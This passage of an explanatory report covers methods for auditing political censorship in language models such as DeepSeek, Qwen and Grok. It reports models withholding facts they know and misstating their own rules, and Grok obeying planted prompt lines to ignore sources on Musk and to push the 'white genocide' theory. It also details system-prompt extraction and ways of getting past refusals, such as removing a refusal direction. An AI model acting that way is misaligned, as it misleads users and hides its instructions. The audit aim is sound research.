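Third-party hosts may add their own filters or system prompts. When Naseh and colleagues tested V3, Microsoft may have been running harm classifiers alongside it like those in its Azure OpenAI Service. Such a filter could explain some of V3's 48 flat refusals, but not its 1,296 pro-Beijing answers. One sentence in a system prompt can also change a model's behaviour, as the next section describes.

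When the comparison gives a puzzling result, testing another host can help. Baidu-Chat began offering DeepSeek's models in 2025, so the same weights may be available from DeepSeek, from Baidu, from an American cloud company and on the auditor's own machine. If a question fails on both Chinese services but works elsewhere, the likely cause is the services' filters. If only one of the four hosts gives a strange result, that host has probably changed something.

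### Testing whether an API serves the published weights

A host may compress a model or train it further without telling its customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for detecting such changes. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a local copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and tests whether both sets of answers could come from the same probability distribution.

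The test compares how much the answers resemble each other within each set and between the sets. Let x and x′ be two local answers, y and y′ two API answers, and k a score for the similarity of two texts, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. The test estimates

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average. This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is zero if both sets come from the same distribution. If they don't, two answers from different sets tend to be less alike than two from the same set, and it becomes positive.

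For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, one of them an apology, and the local copy apologises 60% of the time and the API 90%. Here k is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Two local answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two API answers with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A local answer matches an API answer with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The result is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

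With a limited number of answers, the estimate will rarely be zero even for identical models. The auditor therefore pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the estimate, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the original estimate is larger than 990 of the shuffled ones, a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time between identical models.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin report that their test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against a range of alterations, using about ten answers per prompt. They tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's published weights. A third-party host is therefore a poor substitute for a local run unless the auditor has tested the host.

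A censorship audit should run this test on neutral prompts, because a filter on Tiananmen questions would make the answers differ even if the weights were the same. If the API passes but its answers to political prompts differ from the downloaded model's, the host has probably added something aimed at politics. If it fails, the cause could be compression, a hidden system prompt, another temperature or a different model.

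A host could still pass the test if it sent only sensitive questions to a second model and used the published weights for everything else. The auditor would then probably mistake the second model's refusals for a filter's.

A newer method, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), needs only one answer from the API for each prompt. The tester uses the local model to score that answer and several of its own, then finds where the API's answer ranks among the local ones. With nine local answers, an API running the same model should be equally likely to take any of the ten places, apart from ties. If its answers keep ranking near the bottom, the local model assigns them a lower probability than its own, and the API is probably running something else. Because each prompt is sent only once and can be an ordinary question, a provider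 would find it harder to recognise the test and treat those requests differently.

### Measurements of Qwen in late 2026

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most widely discussed downloadable models of late 2026. CBS News reported on 2 October that people had downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times and that American companies such as Airbnb and Uber used it. The report was based on research by Hirundo, which alters open models to remove unwanted behaviour and was about to publish its own version of Qwen.

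A second company, Interpretic AI, measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B and released a modified version of the model on 31 October. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, Interpretic used questions that two researchers had published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* and asked them in Chinese. A language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects to be censored. It judged four of the modified version's answers to be censored.

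Nous Research, an American AI lab, got a very different figure when it tested the same Qwen model. It found propaganda in 22% of the answers, and in 1% after retraining the model, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*.

| Company | Model | Questions | Original model | Company's modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% censored | 3.5% |
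| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | Its own evaluation | 22% containing propaganda | 1% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 500 questions it wrote itself | 46.6% with censorship, bias or propaganda | 4.0% |

Interpretic and Nous started from the same published weights, so the gap between 86.7% and 22% must come from how they tested. They used different questions and definitions, and Interpretic asked only in Chinese, the language in which models tend to be most restricted. An auditor who took the app's rate from one study and the local rate from another could therefore find a large "host effect" where there was none.

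All three companies offer a modified model, and a high rate for the original makes their work look more valuable. On its page, Interpretic doesn't state which model judged the answers or whether anyone checked a sample by hand. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of the Interpretic or Hirundo figures and no response from the Qwen team. The direction of the results is still credible because SpeechMap, a public research project, found broad censorship in the earlier Qwen3 open models in May 2025, especially when it asked questions in Chinese.

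Testing a modified model against the original reverses the usual comparison, because the host stays the same and the weights change. If the new weights answer questions that the old ones refused under the same prompt and template, the refusals depended on the old weights. Nous concludes that the bias was "applied late" and "applied thin", because about 53 million tokens of further training removed most of it. This is consistent with the bias coming from post-training, but the ease of removing a behaviour doesn't show when the model learned it, and new training can hide a behaviour without erasing it. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct, so a fall from 98 to four doesn't mean that 94 more answers are true.

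Chinese law gives companies one possible reason to restrict only their own services. The rules of August 2023 don't cover research and applications that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, and anoni.net found no provision on publishing weights. A company could in principle comply by filtering its own service and releasing an unrestricted model. The downloadable Qwen models may be restricted because Alibaba trains one model for both its own service and the downloadable release, but no published source confirms this.

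### When the weights are not public

Alibaba offers Qwen-Max only as a service and doesn't publish its weights. SpeechMap's test of the model produced many API errors, which the project interpreted as an extra layer of censorship at the API, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. Such errors can show that a filter is present even when outsiders can't examine the model. The auditor still has to read each error message, since errors can also come from usage limits or a busy server.

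The auditor can also compare the app with the API. Suppose the app withholds 40 of 100 answers and the API withholds 25 of the same 40. The app's own layers caused the 15 failures that occur only in the app. If ten of the API's 25 failures come with a content error, a filter caused those ten. The remaining 15 API failures might come from the weights, from an instruction that the provider adds to API requests, or from a filter that returns an ordinary-looking refusal. Without the weights, the auditor can't run the model on another host to tell these explanations apart.

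An open model gives only weak evidence about a closed model from the same company. QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 of 10,030 questions when it ran locally, while Interpretic judged 87% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers to sensitive questions to be censored. Different questions, languages and scoring account for some of that gap, but the two models may also have had very different training. An auditor therefore can't use an open Qwen model to determine how much of Qwen-Max's behaviour comes from its weights.

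Some closed models are also sold through another company's cloud. If a refusal occurs on the developer's API but not on the other company's cloud, the developer's own service is probably adding it. If it occurs on both, it could come from the weights, but the two companies could also be using the same filter or the same hidden instructions.

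## Testing whether a hidden system prompt is responsible

When the weights are private, a refusal that the model wrote itself may come from its training or from a hidden system prompt, which can be just a few words that the operator adds to every conversation. The prompt leaves little trace. The operator's software adds it on the server, so it doesn't appear in a recording of the user's traffic. It causes no error code or retraction, and the model fits its wording to the question just as it does when it follows its training.

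A system prompt can supply facts as well as prohibitions. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two Claude models to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Willison reproduces a passage from a Claude system prompt that describes these events, which happened after the model's training data ended, and tells the model to confirm them if asked. A user who asks gets an answer in Claude's usual style, but its content came from Anthropic. The passage fills a gap in the model's knowledge, but a false account would be just as hard to notice.

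### Getting the model to repeat its instructions

The system prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so the model can often repeat it. Researchers call this prompt extraction and usually study it as a security problem, because companies treat their prompts as trade secrets. An auditor who uses it to look for a hidden prompt needs to know its error rate, since a model can also make up plausible instructions that no operator gave it.

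Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how accurately prompts can be extracted by testing with prompts they already knew. They gave prompts from three collections to 11 models, sent up to 105 extraction requests for each prompt, and had software choose the most credible result. They counted a result as an approximate match if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By this standard, they recovered 68% of the prompts from Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from Llama-2-chat-70B. They recovered every sentence word for word in 42.5% to 74.1% of cases, depending on the model.

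The software scored each result by how well it agreed with the others, on the assumption that made-up results would vary between attempts. When its confidence score was at least 90%, the result was correct more than 90% of the time, except with Alpaca-7B, where the figure was about 80%.

The 90% standard is too lenient for a censorship audit. A copy of a 1,168-token prompt could meet it with 116 tokens missing, and the instruction that censored Grok in February 2025 was only eleven words long. Many of the test prompts were also far shorter than the ones companies use.

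In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated system prompt extraction with an AI agent and reported success on all 41 commercial models they tried. But they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar texts. When they graded the texts, only one model, Grok, had given its prompt word for word. 29% of the models gave a detailed description, and 68% gave little more than their name and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

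Some of those 68% may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' APIs, and 23 of the models have downloadable weights. A host has little reason to write secret instructions for a model that anyone can run. The generic text could be how the model learned to describe itself, which would also explain why it was so consistent. Zheng and colleagues' results for Grok and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, closely matched copies of the real prompts, but both systems disclosed their instructions readily, so the match is little evidence about the models that gave only generic answers.

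### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

If several attempts produce the same answer, the model isn't inventing a new one each time, but it may be repeating the same false one. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never named the right one however they were asked. The researchers acknowledge that their consistency score measures agreement, not accuracy.

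Web search can also produce false agreement. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* discusses a text that a user obtained from Grok 4 Heavy, a slower and more expensive version of Grok 4. The model may have found the regular Grok 4's prompt through a web search. Ten users could all get the same wrong prompt this way. Auditors should therefore switch search off for at least some attempts, where the app allows it.

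When the API accepts a system prompt from the user, the auditor can measure how reliable extraction is on the same model. The auditor writes several prompts, each with one line about a political subject, and counts how often extraction recovers that line. The auditor then repeats the requests with no system prompt and counts how often the model invents a similar line. Suppose extraction recovers the planted line in 18 of 20 trials, and the model invents one in 1 of 20. Finding such a line in the app is then 18 times as likely if the line is there as if it isn't, and failing to find one is 9.5 times as likely if the line isn't there as if it is.

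The calibration can fail if the app protects its prompt and the API doesn't. Zhang and colleagues simulated a filter that returned an empty answer whenever the output repeated five consecutive tokens of the prompt. Their ordinary requests then had a success rate of zero on all three models they tested, including GPT-4. An empty result from an app may therefore mean only that a filter is blocking the prompt.

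### Why genuine copies differ

Operators rewrite their prompts often, so two genuine copies may not match. *AISPA* (2026), a study of system prompts from six public collections, compared two copies of the GPT-5 prompt and found that they overlapped by 26.1%, because the collectors had obtained them on different dates with different tools switched on. The study found no second copy for 38 prompts. The evidence that those prompts are authentic is the collectors' own statement that they repeated each extraction in separate conversations and checked that the text suited the product.

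Users of the same service can also receive different prompts on the same day. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later published the Grok 3 prompt as a template, and Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* reproduces part of it in Chinese. Some lines appear only if search or memory is on, and one instruction uses "tap" for phone users and "click" for computer users. An auditor who finds a line in only one of two accounts should compare their settings before suspecting that the company targets particular users.

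The template also helps check copies that users extracted before xAI published it. phrawzty's *Grok (x.ai) prompt* (2025), posted on 27 April 2025, contains the lines about search and memory. Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), dated 4 May, opens with almost the same list of abilities. Neither user could have taken this text from xAI's publication, so the match is good evidence that both extractions were real.

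A copy can also be genuine in substance but useless for finding a single instruction. Leaked System Prompts has another copy of the Grok 3 prompt, dated 23 April, in which the model shortened its instructions and rearranged them under headings. The list of tools is still recognisable, but a reader can't tell whether the model dropped a short line about a politician.

Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet and compared it with a version that an Anthropic employee had posted about a week earlier. Every copy they extracted lacked the same three sentences, which covered helping users to express widely held views, avoiding stereotypes, and answering questions on controversial topics. A political audit based on these copies would have missed the most relevant part of the prompt. The researchers think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime, but the model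 could also have left out the same sentences each time. Agreement between attempts can't show which explanation is right.

### Grok in February and May 2025

xAI's Grok provides the clearest public cases of political control through a prompt. Soon after Grok 3 came out in February 2025, users noticed that it named Elon Musk and Donald Trump when asked who spread the most misinformation on X. By 23 February, some users had extracted a new instruction from its system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

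*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking for approval and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out. When Futurism's *Get Grokked* repeated the test, Grok again described Musk as a frequently named source of disinformation, and the instruction was gone from the extracted text.

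Few findings about chatbot censorship are as well supported as this one, because users recovered a specific sentence, the sentence matched the change in the answers, the company confirmed it, and the answers changed back after the company removed it. If users had not recovered the sentence, an outsider would have seen only a chatbot that searched the web and gave a slightly different answer.

According to a post quoted by MacRumors (2025), the instruction was in the part of the prompt that returns search results. It was unusual for a restriction because it changed which sources the model could use instead of blocking the question. An auditor who extracted the prompt with search switched off might never have seen it, so auditors should extract the prompt once after a question that triggers a search and once after one that doesn't.

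In April, Grok again stopped naming the two men. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both said identifying the largest source was difficult, even after the reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed, but nobody outside the company could check this because xAI did not yet publish its prompts. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control on the server. If both models changed at the same time, a change to something they shared, such as the search step, seems at least as likely as separate retraining.

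On 14 May, Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. When asked how often HBO had changed its name, it gave the correct number and then added a paragraph on the killing of white farmers (Fortune, 2025). The sudden start and the variety of questions suggested an instruction present in every conversation. Retraining would not normally produce such a narrow change overnight, although switching to a different model could.

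xAI said that someone had altered the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, without authorisation, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes the statement, which confirms that the prompt was responsible but doesn't give the altered wording.

Users had Grok's own account of its prompt. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok claimed in several replies that it had instructions to treat the "genocide" as real. This fits poorly with the HBO answer, which says that courts and experts attribute the killings to general crime and that Grok is sceptical of "both narratives". Another text that Grok gave as its prompt reportedly called for scepticism towards mainstream accounts, which fits the HBO answer better. That instruction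 could also explain why Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust on 15 May, although xAI did not say whether the two were connected. The prompt was certainly the cause, but we still can't be sure how it was worded.

### What the published prompts let others check

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It also announced stricter review of changes and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

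Because the official prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast was published, Zheng and colleagues could compare it with the one they had extracted. The similarity score was 0.89, where 1 means that the scoring model detects no difference in meaning. This confirms that the extraction was broadly right. However, adding one sentence about a politician to a long prompt would barely change the score, so an auditor also needs to compare the texts line by line.

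It also became easier to connect changes in Grok's behaviour with changes in its instructions. In July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on new instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) gives the wording as "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Both reports appeared within days of the change. Critics could quote the instruction instead of inferring it from Grok's answers.

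The published record had a gap, though. That same week, Grok praised Hitler and repeated extremist claims for 16 hours. xAI partly blamed an instruction describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Willison couldn't find that text in the history of the published prompts. He attributes such gaps to xAI updating the public copy by hand and recommends publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Until a company does that, a line in its published prompt is good evidence that the instruction exists, but other instructions may be in use without being published.

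### Putting the suspected instruction back

An auditor who has recovered a suspicious line from a hidden system prompt can test whether it produces the behaviour. If the app's model has downloadable weights, the auditor can run the model locally with the recovered prompt, then with the same prompt minus the suspicious line. Everything else stays the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the line. Running the model with no system prompt shows whether the rest of the prompt also has an effect.

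Suppose the local model withholds a share u of its answers without the line and a share w with it, while the app withholds a share a. The line then accounts for

(w − u) / (a − u)

of the gap between the app and the local model. With u = 5%, w = 25% and a = 30%, this is 80%, which leaves a fifth of the gap for filters, missing lines or chance.

A high figure shows that the line could cause the behaviour, but so could almost any blunt instruction to avoid the subject. The auditor learns more by testing predictions that don't follow from the original observation. If Grok's February instruction was the cause, for example, switching search off should have brought Musk's name back, because there would have been no sources to ignore. When only a paraphrase of the prompt is available, the auditor should try several wordings. If the results vary widely, the test can't identify the original instruction.

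An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides evidence that extracted prompts reproduce a service's behaviour. They built 60 services by giving each of six models ten secret prompts, extracted the prompts, and ran each extracted prompt on all six models. For each service, they chose the model whose answers were most similar to the service's. They identified the right model in 43 of 60 cases, whereas guessing would be expected to get ten right. The secret prompts were ordinary task instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would reproduce a political restriction.

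Nobody outside xAI could run this test on Grok 3 in the spring of 2025 because its weights weren't public. xAI offers the weights of Grok-1 on its GitHub page, but an instruction may affect an old model quite differently from a newer one.

For closed models, the auditor can use the developer's API, which often leaves out the app's system prompt and lets the user supply one. The auditor asks the same questions in the app, through the API with no system prompt, and through the API with the recovered prompt.

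| App | API, no prompt | API, recovered prompt | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | Answers | Withholds | The recovered prompt, or one with a similar effect |
| Withholds | Answers | Answers | A filter, the search step, or a line missing from the recovered prompt |
| Withholds | Withholds | Withholds | The weights, or something that the provider adds to API requests |

The first row gives the strongest result because the behaviour disappears without the instructions and returns with them. That result still depends on the app and the API using the same version of the model. In the third row, the model's own refusal may hide a restriction in the prompt.

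A company can also use a prompt to suppress behaviour that no prompt caused. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, which suggested a secret instruction. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what its maker or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to stop this. If the explanation is right, the behaviour came from the model's training and its access to search, so stopping it with a new prompt doesn't show that the old prompt caused it.

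### Asking the model about its own rules

A simpler method is to ask the chatbot whether it has instructions about a subject. Models readily answer such questions, but they may be wrong. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy whether its system prompt forbade it to reveal the prompt, it said yes. Willison later added that what looked like a refusal might have been the page failing to display the formatting marks in the prompt. If so, the model confirmed a rule that didn't exist because the user had suggested it.

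A rule in a system prompt is text that the model can copy, but a rule learned in training is spread over the model's weights. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested whether a model could report a rule of the second kind. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training examples never stated the ban. One version learned from 900 corrected recipes and another from a reward for leaving the ingredients out.

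The model avoided all five banned ingredients in 4% of its answers about what it would cook with before training, and in about 90% afterwards. But when Agarwal asked the trained models to list what they would avoid that a traditional chef would use, they named on average 0.16 of the five ingredients after learning from examples and 0.07 after learning from rewards. The untrained model, which had no ban, named 0.48. Adding 20 training examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not change the score.

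A leading question gave an even more misleading result. Agarwal told the models that their training had taught them to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones. The untrained model, for which this was false, named at least one of the five in 65% of its answers. The trained models, for which it was true, did so in only about 19%. An auditor relying on these answers would have concluded that the untrained model had the rule.

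The trained model did better when asked about a specific dish. When it said whether it would use an ingredient, the recipe it then wrote matched 87.8% of the time. Always guessing that it would treat each ingredient as it usually does would have been right 77.4% of the time. For a political audit, this suggests asking the model how it would answer a particular question about 1989 and comparing its prediction with its actual answer, since asking it to list forbidden subjects may reveal very little.

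Agarwal's experiment was very different from political censorship. It tested one small model on five ingredients in 100 dishes and checked the answers by searching for the ingredients' names. A company that trains a model on thousands of political refusals may also include explanations of the policy, which could make the rule easier for the model to report. Agarwal warns against extending the result to safety training without much broader tests. The experiment does show that a model can follow a rule reliably and still fail to list it, so a chatbot's claim to have no political restrictions is weak evidence that it has none.

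## Testing whether the model knows what it does not say

If a downloaded model still gives a bad answer when the auditor runs it locally with no system prompt or filter, the cause is in the weights. For example, the model might say that the army restored order in Beijing in 1989 and mention no deaths. The knowledge may be absent, because the model never learned that soldiers shot people. It may be distorted, because the model learned about 1989 mainly from censored texts. Or it may be withheld, because the model learned the facts in pretraining but post-training taught it not to state them.

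Here, a model "knows" a fact if an auditor can extract it from the weights by a method that does not itself supply the fact. The three explanations predict different results when an auditor tries this.

| Test | Absent | Distorted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh answers | Invented details that keep changing | Much the same slanted account each time | Refusals or the official line, with an occasional correct answer |
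| The same question in another language | Still no facts | Possibly better, if that language has uncensored sources | Often still restricted |
| The model before post-training | No facts | Already slanted | The true account |
| Further training on unrelated honest answers | No gain | Little gain | Facts appear |

In real models, censorship will often come from both the pretraining data and post-training. A model pretrained on state media in Chinese and the foreign press in English may have learned both accounts of 1989, and post-training may then determine which one it gives.

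### Western models that learned from censored text

Companies outside China do not have to follow Beijing's rules, so a slant in their models can show what censored training text does without deliberate political training. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta between November 2024 and January 2025. They sent each request in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, changing only the characters and keeping the words and grammar the same, so translation errors could not explain a difference in the answers.

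Each request was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The subjects were 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor, 500 people from a database of political prisoners, 65 topics the researchers picked, and 491 random nouns as a control. The researchers sent every request ten times. In one example, ChatGPT's answer in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs described crafts and festivals and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in Traditional characters described surveillance, camps and genocide.

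To measure this across thousands of answers, the researchers trained a classifier on articles from Baidu's encyclopedia, which has to obey the censors, and from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. On new material, it correctly sorted 91% of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. But it may be picking up regional vocabulary rather than censorship, because Taiwanese and mainland writers use different words for many ordinary things. The researchers converted Traditional characters to Simplified ones before scoring, but this leaves those words in place.

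The classifier rated significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as censored for GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. Llama also showed a significant difference on the random nouns, so three models had a gap confined to sensitive subjects. Traditional answers were significantly more opinionated for four models, but two of those also differed on the nouns. No model had a gap confined to sensitive subjects on both measures. GPT-4o came closest, since it also passed a separate test of which adjectives its answers associated with each subject. An auditor who repeats the study should test directly whether the gap is larger for sensitive subjects than for nouns, because with thousands of answers even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

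The refusals are weaker evidence of censorship. Ahmed and colleagues treated any significant difference in refusals between the scripts as a possible sign of censorship bias, but five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional Chinese, the less censored script. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, so ordinary safety training probably explains much of this.

Ahmed and colleagues showed that censored text is available for models to learn from. Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, contained pages from 325 of the 326 websites they checked that follow Chinese information controls. Meta trained Llama on it and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it, although the companies have not disclosed what went into the newer models. The researchers accept that they can make only limited causal claims, since the two scripts also differ in culture and in the amount of text available. Someone auditing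 a Chinese model can use the gap in Western models as a rough estimate of how much slant to expect from the text alone.

### What answers in English can show

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, looked for censorship beyond what the training text would cause. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five models from elsewhere. Casademunt and colleagues summarise the result as higher refusal rates, shorter answers and more inaccuracy in the Chinese models. If censored Chinese text were the only cause, the gap should largely close in English, where a model can draw on sources not subject to Chinese censorship. The gap remained in the English answers, which Pan and Xu took as a sign that the developers had intervened.

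This inference depends on how far the effect of Chinese text carries over into English answers. A model has one set of weights for all languages, so some of it probably does. Suppose a Chinese model gives inaccurate answers to 40% of the questions in Chinese and 25% in English, while foreign models are at 5% in both. The gap is then 35 points in Chinese and 20 in English. Let T be the part of the Chinese gap that comes from censored text, I the part that comes from intervention, and t the share of the text's effect that carries over into English:

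T + I = 35 and tT + I = 20, so T = 15 / (1 − t).

If nothing carries over, the text accounts for 15 points and intervention for 20. If half carries over, the text accounts for 30 points and intervention for only five. If about 57% carries over, the text accounts for all 35. Without an estimate of how much carries over, the English answers can't show how many points are due to the text and how many to intervention.

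Refusals are better evidence of intervention by the developer than inaccuracies are, because newspaper articles and encyclopedias rarely contain an assistant declining to answer. The developer could also have intervened by filtering the English text before pretraining, so that the model never learned the facts. Comparing Chinese and foreign models can't distinguish this from refusals added later. The models also differ in size and age, and a smaller or older one will give shorter and less accurate answers about any country, so the comparison needs neutral questions as well.

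### Comparing a model with its own earlier version

Comparing models within one family avoids most of these problems. Some developers publish both the finished assistant and its base model, the version saved after pretraining and before post-training. Both were trained on the same pretraining text, so if the base model gives the true account and the assistant does not, something after pretraining caused the change.

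A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so putting the same question to both would mix up censorship with the ability to hold a conversation. The auditor can instead give both models the opening of an ordinary document, c, and compare the probabilities of a true and a false continuation:

odds = p(true | c) / p(false | c).

Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.02 to a sentence saying that soldiers fired on protesters and 0.002 to a matching denial, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the truth. The assistant assigns them 0.001 and 0.004, so its odds are 1 to 4. Post-training has moved the odds by a factor of 40 towards the denial. The auditor repeats the comparison with true and false statements about the San Francisco earthquake. If those odds hardly differ between the two models, the change is specific to the political subject.

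The two continuations should be about equally long, because each extra token lowers a continuation's total probability. The auditor should also try several openings, because a base model given what looks like the start of a state-media report will tend to continue it as one, whatever else it has learned. Recent pretraining data also includes chatbot conversations, so a base model may have learned some refusals before any post-training.

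If the base model already assigns a higher probability to the denial than to the true account, the slant came from the pretraining text, although the model may also have learned the true account and may produce it after a different opening. If both models assign a higher probability to the true account in ordinary text but the assistant denies the killings in conversation, the restriction depends on the chat format. This test is possible only if the developer has published the base model.

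### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

A reasoning model gives the auditor two texts from the same attempt, its reasoning and its final answer. Qiu and colleagues used this on DeepSeek-R1, with the 646 subjects taken from censored articles. For each subject they split the topic into words and calculated

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning).

In 72 cases the relevance was zero, meaning that the reasoning contained at least one topic word and the answer contained none. These cases are 11.4% of the 634 non-empty replies. The paper gives 11.1%, which is their share of all 646 subjects, but the difference is unimportant. Suppression was most common on subjects about legal institutions, politics and history, and there was none on subjects about technology and the environment.

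None of the 20 neutral subjects scored zero. If their true rate were also 11.4%, this would happen 9% of the time, so the control is too small to be strong evidence on its own. The neutral subjects were also nearly all foreign events or general themes, and the request about them left out the words "in China". However, the sensitive subjects' relevance scores were significantly lower overall than those of the neutral subjects.

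A relevance of zero shows that the model changed the subject between its reasoning and its answer, but not that it withheld a fact. The topic words came from the question, so their appearance in the reasoning proves only that the model had processed the question. To show that the model withheld knowledge, the auditor needs a detail, such as a name or a number of deaths, that appears in the reasoning but in neither the question nor the answer. Counting topic words can also mislead, because a full and accurate answer may refer to the event as "the incident", while propaganda may repeat every topic word.

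Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have written if it had followed its reasoning, by giving that reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 and treating V3's text as the expected answer. The words most often missing from R1's real answers included "comment", "dimension", "objective" and "core". These are words for planning a commentary, so V3 may have used them only because it was responding to a plan. The absence of "transparency" from the answers on 52 event-based subjects is more suggestive of censorship. But V3 also withholds answers on Chinese politics, as Naseh and colleagues found, so its text is a poor standard for what an uncensored model would say.

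The researchers used DeepSeek's own API, so a program on the server could in principle have replaced some answers after the model finished. Running the same questions on downloaded weights would rule out this possibility. That test could also help explain why R1 produced on-topic reasoning here, in Chinese, when it usually skipped its reasoning before withholding answers to Naseh and colleagues' English questions.

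### Facts that surface on repeated asking

Casademunt and colleagues ran the most direct test for withheld knowledge, on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They used the 90 questions and the list of more than 1,500 checked facts described earlier, and collected ten answers to each question.

The researchers first calculated the average share of the facts that a user would get from one answer. It was 45% for the 32B model, 14% for the 8B model, and 82% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose own answers had supplied the facts. They then calculated the share that an interrogator could get from all ten answers together, counting a fact if the answers mentioned it more often than they contradicted it. That share was 69% for the 32B model and 26% for the 8B model.

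Requiring that more answers mention a fact than contradict it guards against lucky guesses. One of the facts is that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996. A model that picked at random from ten plausible years would have a 65% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten answers, but it would be right more often than wrong in about one set of ten answers in 7,000. The rule protects less well if the model makes the same guess every time, so a long list of specific facts is much better evidence than any one of them.

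The 8B model's results are harder to interpret. For 44% of the facts, its answers contradicted the fact more often than they stated it, and they never mentioned another 30%. On their own, these figures don't show whether the model didn't know the facts, distorted them or withheld them. Casademunt and colleagues therefore tried several elicitation methods, which are meant to make a model more likely to state what it knows. The next table gives the share of facts that appeared in ten answers.

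| Method | Qwen3, 32B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| An instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Pushing the activations towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Removing an internal direction linked to refusal, as the next section explains | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Earlier examples in the conversation | 85.9% | 49.7% |
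| Text completion outside the chat format | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Further training on honesty examples | 77.3% | 73.2% |

The last row matters most for the 8B model. A Qwen model had generated the training examples, which were conversations where the assistant assessed whether its previous reply had been honest, on matters such as preparing for an English test. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the training couldn't have taught the model who led a protest or when police arrested a dissident. Since the share of facts surfaced still rose from 26% to 73%, most of the additional facts must already have been in the weights.

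Casademunt and colleagues also assembled 1,800 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects with answers from GPT-4.1-mini. A model trained on those could give better answers because it had just learned them, so an improvement would not show what it knew before. The same objection applies to any "decensored" model whose maker included political answers in the retraining.

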